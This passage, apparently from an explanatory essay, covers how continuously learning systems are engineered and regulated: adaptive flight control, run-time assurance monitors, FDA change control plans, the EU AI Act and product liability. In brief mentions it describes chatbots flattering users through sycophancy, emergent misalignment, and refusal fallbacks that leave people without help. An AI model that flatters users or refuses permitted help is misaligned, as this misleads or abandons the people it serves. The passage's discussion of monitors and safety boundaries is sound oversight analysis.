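Each repair requires some knowledge that the original law seemed to make unnecessary. The dead zone works only if its designers know a bound on the disturbance. With a push of 3, $\theta$ would pass −26 before the error fell below 0.1. The limit on $\theta$ must lie between −3 and −26 so that the controller can still reach the ideal setting, and choosing it requires a rough idea of the hidden dynamics. Leakage doesn't need such a bound, but when nothing is wrong it gradually erases a good setting until an error returns. The penalty in Hardt's retraining example similarly made the predictions settle but left them permanently wrong.

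Hussain and colleagues proved that a parameter limit keeps the error bounded for any bounded command, for a class of hidden dynamics that includes the example from Rohrs and colleagues. This guarantee is weaker than the original promise that the error would vanish, but it was enough to make the method respectable again. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) describes adaptive control as widely used in industry.

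### Neural networks on an F-15

In 2006, NASA let a neural network learn in flight on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The underlying controller used an approximate model of the aircraft to calculate how to move the control surfaces. The network added corrections and adjusted them whenever the aircraft's response differed from that of a reference model, without diagnosing the cause.

The engineers used software to simulate failures. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes) describes a test in which one of the horizontal tail surfaces behaved as if it had frozen. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* (Bosworth) reports another in which the aircraft suddenly became less stable, and learning improved its stability margins.

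Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the network had given little or no improvement when control surfaces failed. The system was also prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. They redesigned the adaptive part in response. A proof about the controller and the aircraft doesn't cover the pilot, who is also a kind of learner.

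The network could fly only because the aircraft didn't depend on it. It ran on a single research computer with no duplicate, but limits restricted the corrections it could send, and the pilot or an automatic monitor could disengage it and return to the F-15's conventional controls.

NASA chose a much simpler kind of learning for its Moon rocket, the Space Launch System. NASA (2015) describes an addition to a fixed controller that raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its path and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. The design borrows from the MH-96, but the fixed controller provides most of the control, and engineers can relate the adjustment to ordinary stability margins. NASA tested it in 2013 on an F/A-18 fighter that flew more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

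### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a monitor watches the aircraft's state. If the aircraft reaches a set boundary, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over, so they don't have to prove anything about the learning component.

The boundary has to leave enough room for the recovery. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 100 metres per second and the simple controller needs 400 metres to level off. If the monitor checks twice a second, the aircraft can lose another 50 metres before the monitor reacts, so the boundary has to be at least 450 metres above the ground. The proof depends on the monitor, the simple controller and the physics of the dive, so engineers can retrain the learning component every night without redoing the proof, as long as the aircraft stays the same.

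The US Air Force has used an automatic system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. When a crash into the ground is imminent, the system overrides the human pilot, who is the unverified controller in this case, and pulls the aircraft up. In 2023, machine-learning programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board, and the aircraft could return to its normal controls if the programs exceeded set limits.

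A safety boundary reduces performance. A boundary at 1,000 metres would be safer than one at 450, but it would interrupt many harmless dives, and pilots tend to switch off a system that keeps interrupting them.

### What carries over to systems trained on user data

Run-time assurance transfers well to any harm that a program can recognise before it happens. A coding assistant's software can block every command that deletes files outside the current project, and a hospital can cap the dose that a model may recommend. Such checks don't depend on the model's weights, so they still work after every update. A company on Cursor's five-hour update schedule could keep the same checks all year.

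For most of the failures in adaptive recommenders and chatbots, engineers can't write down a quantity like $V$ and prove that it never rises, because there is no agreed equation for how a listener's taste responds to a playlist or a user's beliefs respond to flattery. The closest equivalent is the condition for retraining to settle, but checking it requires knowing how strong the feedback is, and operators rarely do. Even in aviation, where the equations were good, a hidden delay of a fraction of a second was enough to make the proven guarantees fail.

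Parameter limits are also much less effective for neural networks. In the one-variable example, $\theta$ has a direct physical meaning, and engineers can calculate which values are dangerous. A company can cap how far an update moves a neural network's weights, but nobody knows how to convert that cap into a limit on behaviour.

A safe boundary is also harder to define for a chatbot than for an aircraft, whose altitude is a single number that must stay above zero. Flattering answers may do harm only when hundreds of them accumulate over several months. A company could limit how often its chatbot agrees with users, but no experiment has established where harm begins, and the right limit would probably differ between a novelist who wants encouragement and someone with a delusion.

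The usual candidate for a fallback is the previous version of the model, which passed some tests but which nobody has verified the way engineers verify a recovery manoeuvre. A recommender could instead fall back on a list chosen by editors, and a chatbot could refuse to answer. Either is reasonable for an hour, but over a month the list would go stale and the refusals would leave people without help they had come to rely on. A fallback controller is easier to provide for an aircraft, because the air still responds to the wings as it did before the learning started.

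## Rules for products that change after approval

Regulators normally approve one version of a product. They or the maker issue a certificate stating that the product meets set requirements, and the tests behind it cover only that version. If the maker wants to keep training the product afterwards, the regulator can forbid it, review every new version, or approve a plan in advance that limits what may change and specifies how the maker must test the changes.

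A ban on changes is the simplest rule to enforce, but the product can't improve, and it may get worse as the data it receives changes. Reviewing every version is slow. In Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review*, a consultancy's survey of AI-enabled medical devices, the median wait for FDA clearance was 142 days. Cursor would release about 680 versions of its coding model in that time. Approving a plan for future changes avoids the wait, but the regulator has to judge changes that nobody has made yet.

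### The FDA's change control plans

US device law was designed for devices that stay largely the same after review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and significant changes generally needed a new submission. The FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. The FDA then published detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. The advice isn't binding, but once the FDA has authorised a maker's plan, departing from that plan generally makes the device illegal to sell.

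The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each change the maker intends, such as retraining on data from new patients or accepting images from another brand of scanner. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. The description also covers how often the device will be updated, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether updates will be automatic. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

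The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, then retrain, test and release each new version. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. The maker should compare each new version with the original as well as the latest one, to catch declines that build up over several versions. If a version fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change.

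In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the combined effect of all the changes.

The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, which it also calls continuous learning. It regards them as more complex and suggests that makers set firm boundaries on what the software may change by itself. Rollback appears only in an appendix of questions for makers to consider.

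### A patient monitor, retrained

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care program that monitors signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The authorised plan lets the maker retrain the program to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) stays within a set margin of the original version's.

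The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the margin is three percentage points and the maker tests every version on the same recordings, which contain 1,000 real episodes.

| Version | Episodes detected | False alarms | What the maker may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 400 | Sell it |
| A | 895 | 300 | Release it under the plan |
| B | 870 | 250 | Record the failure and not release it |
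| C, which can also predict episodes before they begin | 900 | 400 | Ask the FDA before marketing it for prediction |

Version A detects 20 episodes that the original missed but misses 25 that the original detected, so its sensitivity is 0.5 points lower. The standard error of this difference is about $\sqrt{20+25}/1000$, or 0.67 points, so the true loss is unlikely to exceed $0.5 + 1.96 \times 0.67 = 1.8$ points. This is within the margin, so the maker can release version A after updating the labelling and telling users.

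A test with only 100 episodes might not have been enough. A version that gained two episodes and lost two would score the same as the original, but it would fail because its true loss could be as high as 3.9 points.

Version C follows the FDA's example of an update that the plan doesn't permit. The maker retrains the model and finds that its sensitivity and false alarm rate are unchanged, but that it can now predict instability. The maker wants to market the device for this purpose. The plan didn't include prediction or a way to test it, so the maker needs a new submission. The maker noticed this side effect of retraining, but an unwanted one could easily go unnoticed if the protocol has no test for it.

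A maker can also break the rules while making a change that the plan lists. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software for a patient group named in its plan, but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. That update also needs a new submission.

### How many devices have plans

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had reached 1,614 authorisations by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 devices that the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The share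 may be rising, since Innolitics counted plans in 30 of the 295 clearances in 2025 (about 10%).

None of these counts shows how many devices learn continuously, and there seems to be no public figure. A device can have a plan without learning continuously. Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease, for example, is a locked device whose maker used a plan to release a retrained version. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the maker had to check that the update was no worse for particular groups of patients.

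Outsiders often can't check how well a plan controls later updates. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* scored the public summaries for 34 radiology devices with plans. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or said how much drift would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain this information, but hospitals choosing a device can't get it from the summaries.

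### Testing the case for bounded plans

Supporters argue that plans bring improvements to patients sooner. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without such plans the approval process could become a bottleneck for devices that learn from clinical use. In the patient monitor example, if version A spared a hospital 100 false alarms a week, a 142-day review would mean about 2,000 more false alarms, and staff who hear too many may respond more slowly to real ones. The plan also commits the maker to a pass mark before anyone knows the result.

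The main worry is that a device that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out. A plan can specify the purpose of retraining and the scores a new version must reach, but nobody can list everything else that retraining will change.

A new version of the monitor could meet the pass mark and still perform much worse for a small group of patients. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test episodes involve children, and the new version detects 30 of those instead of 45. If nothing else changes, overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 88.5%, which is well within the margin even allowing for chance. But the monitor now misses 40% of the children's episodes instead of 10%. The FDA asks makers which high-risk groups they need to test separately, so a good plan would probably catch this. It would be less likely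 to catch the same loss among patients taking a new drug that nobody had thought to list.

Feedback is harder to deal with because treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong, as with the hospital readmission model. If the maker labels each alarm by what happened next, alarms that led to successful treatment will count as false, and a version that raises no alarm for similar patients will score better on a test labelled the same way. The maker could avoid much of the problem by having experts judge the signals recorded up to the moment of the alarm. The FDA asks makers to justify how they establish the correct answers, and here that method matters more than the score required to pass.

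In effect, the FDA approves a way of testing future versions, so the plan's reliability depends on those tests. This is reasonable for a monitor that is updated a few times a year and whose alarms experts can check. It is much less reassuring for rapid automatic updates, because experts would have to label new episodes for every version or keep reusing the same test set, which makes its results less reliable.

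Generative AI is even harder to regulate, because users can ask a medical chatbot almost anything. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses it, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August the agency published a discussion paper with 26 questions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) stresses that this paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Monitoring could reveal changes that nobody thought to include in a plan, but only after patients had been exposed to them.

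### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also allows bounded plans for systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

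If the monitor's maker had documented its retraining in this way, version A would not need a new assessment. Version C would still need one, because marketing it for prediction would change its intended purpose. The Act is much less specific than the FDA about what the documentation has to contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes. A promise to "retrain periodically to maintain accuracy" would give a provider great freedom, and it is unclear whether such a promise would be enough.

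Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. A lender that learns about repayment only from the people it accepts would have to consider this, because the Act treats most credit scoring as high-risk. The wording fits that case well, but it is less suited to a loop that makes everyone's choices more alike without any obvious bias. The phrase "as far as possible" also doesn't specify how much feedback is acceptable.

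None of these high-risk provisions applied yet in early December 2026. They were due to take effect that August, but an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley says entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices.

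Most everyday recommenders and chatbots will remain outside the high-risk rules after those dates, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for. A model that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that ranks songs, films, products or social media posts generally isn't, even if it uses the same algorithm. General chatbots and coding assistants are also usually outside the rules unless their makers intend them for a listed use, so an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would not normally require a conformity assessment.

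Other rules still apply to these products. Chatbot makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and the amendment did not postpone that duty, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The most capable general-purpose models and the largest online platforms also come under EU rules on systemic risks. But these rules don't require anyone to approve each retrained version before its release.

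### Why aviation starts with frozen models

Aviation authorities are starting with locked (or "frozen") systems. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. The first version will cover only frozen models that learned from labelled examples, according to The Air Current. In August 2025, the two bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's work list also includes a study of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning, with a target date of mid-2027.

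The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, also limits its early guidance to models that finish learning before approval. Valot, Fabre and colleagues write in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that EASA's guidance and the draft standard both aim to have developers confirm that a model does its intended job and performs as well on the aircraft as it did in training. Developers can check a frozen model against a fixed level of performance, but if the model kept learning in flight, the result could be out of date after the next flight.

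Freezing also keeps a fleet uniform. If 200 aircraft each learned from their own flights, an airline could soon have 200 different versions of the same program. Engineers would learn little about the other 199 from testing one, and a pilot who moved between aircraft couldn't rely on the same response. After an accident, investigators would have to recover the exact weights in use at the time.

However, a frozen model can't adapt to damage during a flight, which was the goal of NASA's F-15 experiments. Engineers can still retrain it on the ground with data from past flights, but they have to get the new version certified. This delay is easier to accept in aviation than in a music service, because the physics of flight doesn't change as listeners' tastes do. Run-time assurance might eventually let authorities approve a component that learns in flight.

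### Who pays for learned behaviour

Approval rules are meant to prevent harm, while product liability law determines whether a maker has to compensate someone who has been harmed. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. That defence makes sense for a kettle damaged after it was sold, but it could also protect the maker of a program that was safe when sold and learned dangerous behaviour a year later.

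The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and largely closes this gap. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning or gain new features after sale. Makers also cannot use the old defence for defects caused by software updates under their control, or by a lack of updates needed for safety. According to the preamble, a maker who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

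An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, but generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult and the claim is plausible, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. For an adaptive system, lawyers may have to establish which version was running when the damage occurred and how it behaved, so a maker that keeps no old versions could find it hard to defend itself.

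A maker can still argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. Unpredictability alone is unlikely to be enough for this defence. The maker of a sycophantic chatbot could hardly use it now that sycophancy is a well-known problem, although the first company to encounter emergent misalignment might have had a better case.

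The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market. A substantial modification restarts that period, and according to the preamble, such modifications include changes that result from an AI system's continuous learning. This rule is easy to apply to one large update, but with frequent small ones like Cursor's, a court may struggle to identify when the system became a substantially different product.

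The new rules cover products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from 9 December in May. The old directive still covers earlier products, though an earlier product that changes substantially after that date may come under the new rules. Member states have to write the directive into national law, so a claim will also depend on how each country does this.

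The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss. If the patient monitor learned to ignore a kind of emergency and a patient died, the family could have a claim. Someone who lost their savings because a chatbot praised a bad business plan would have to rely on other laws.
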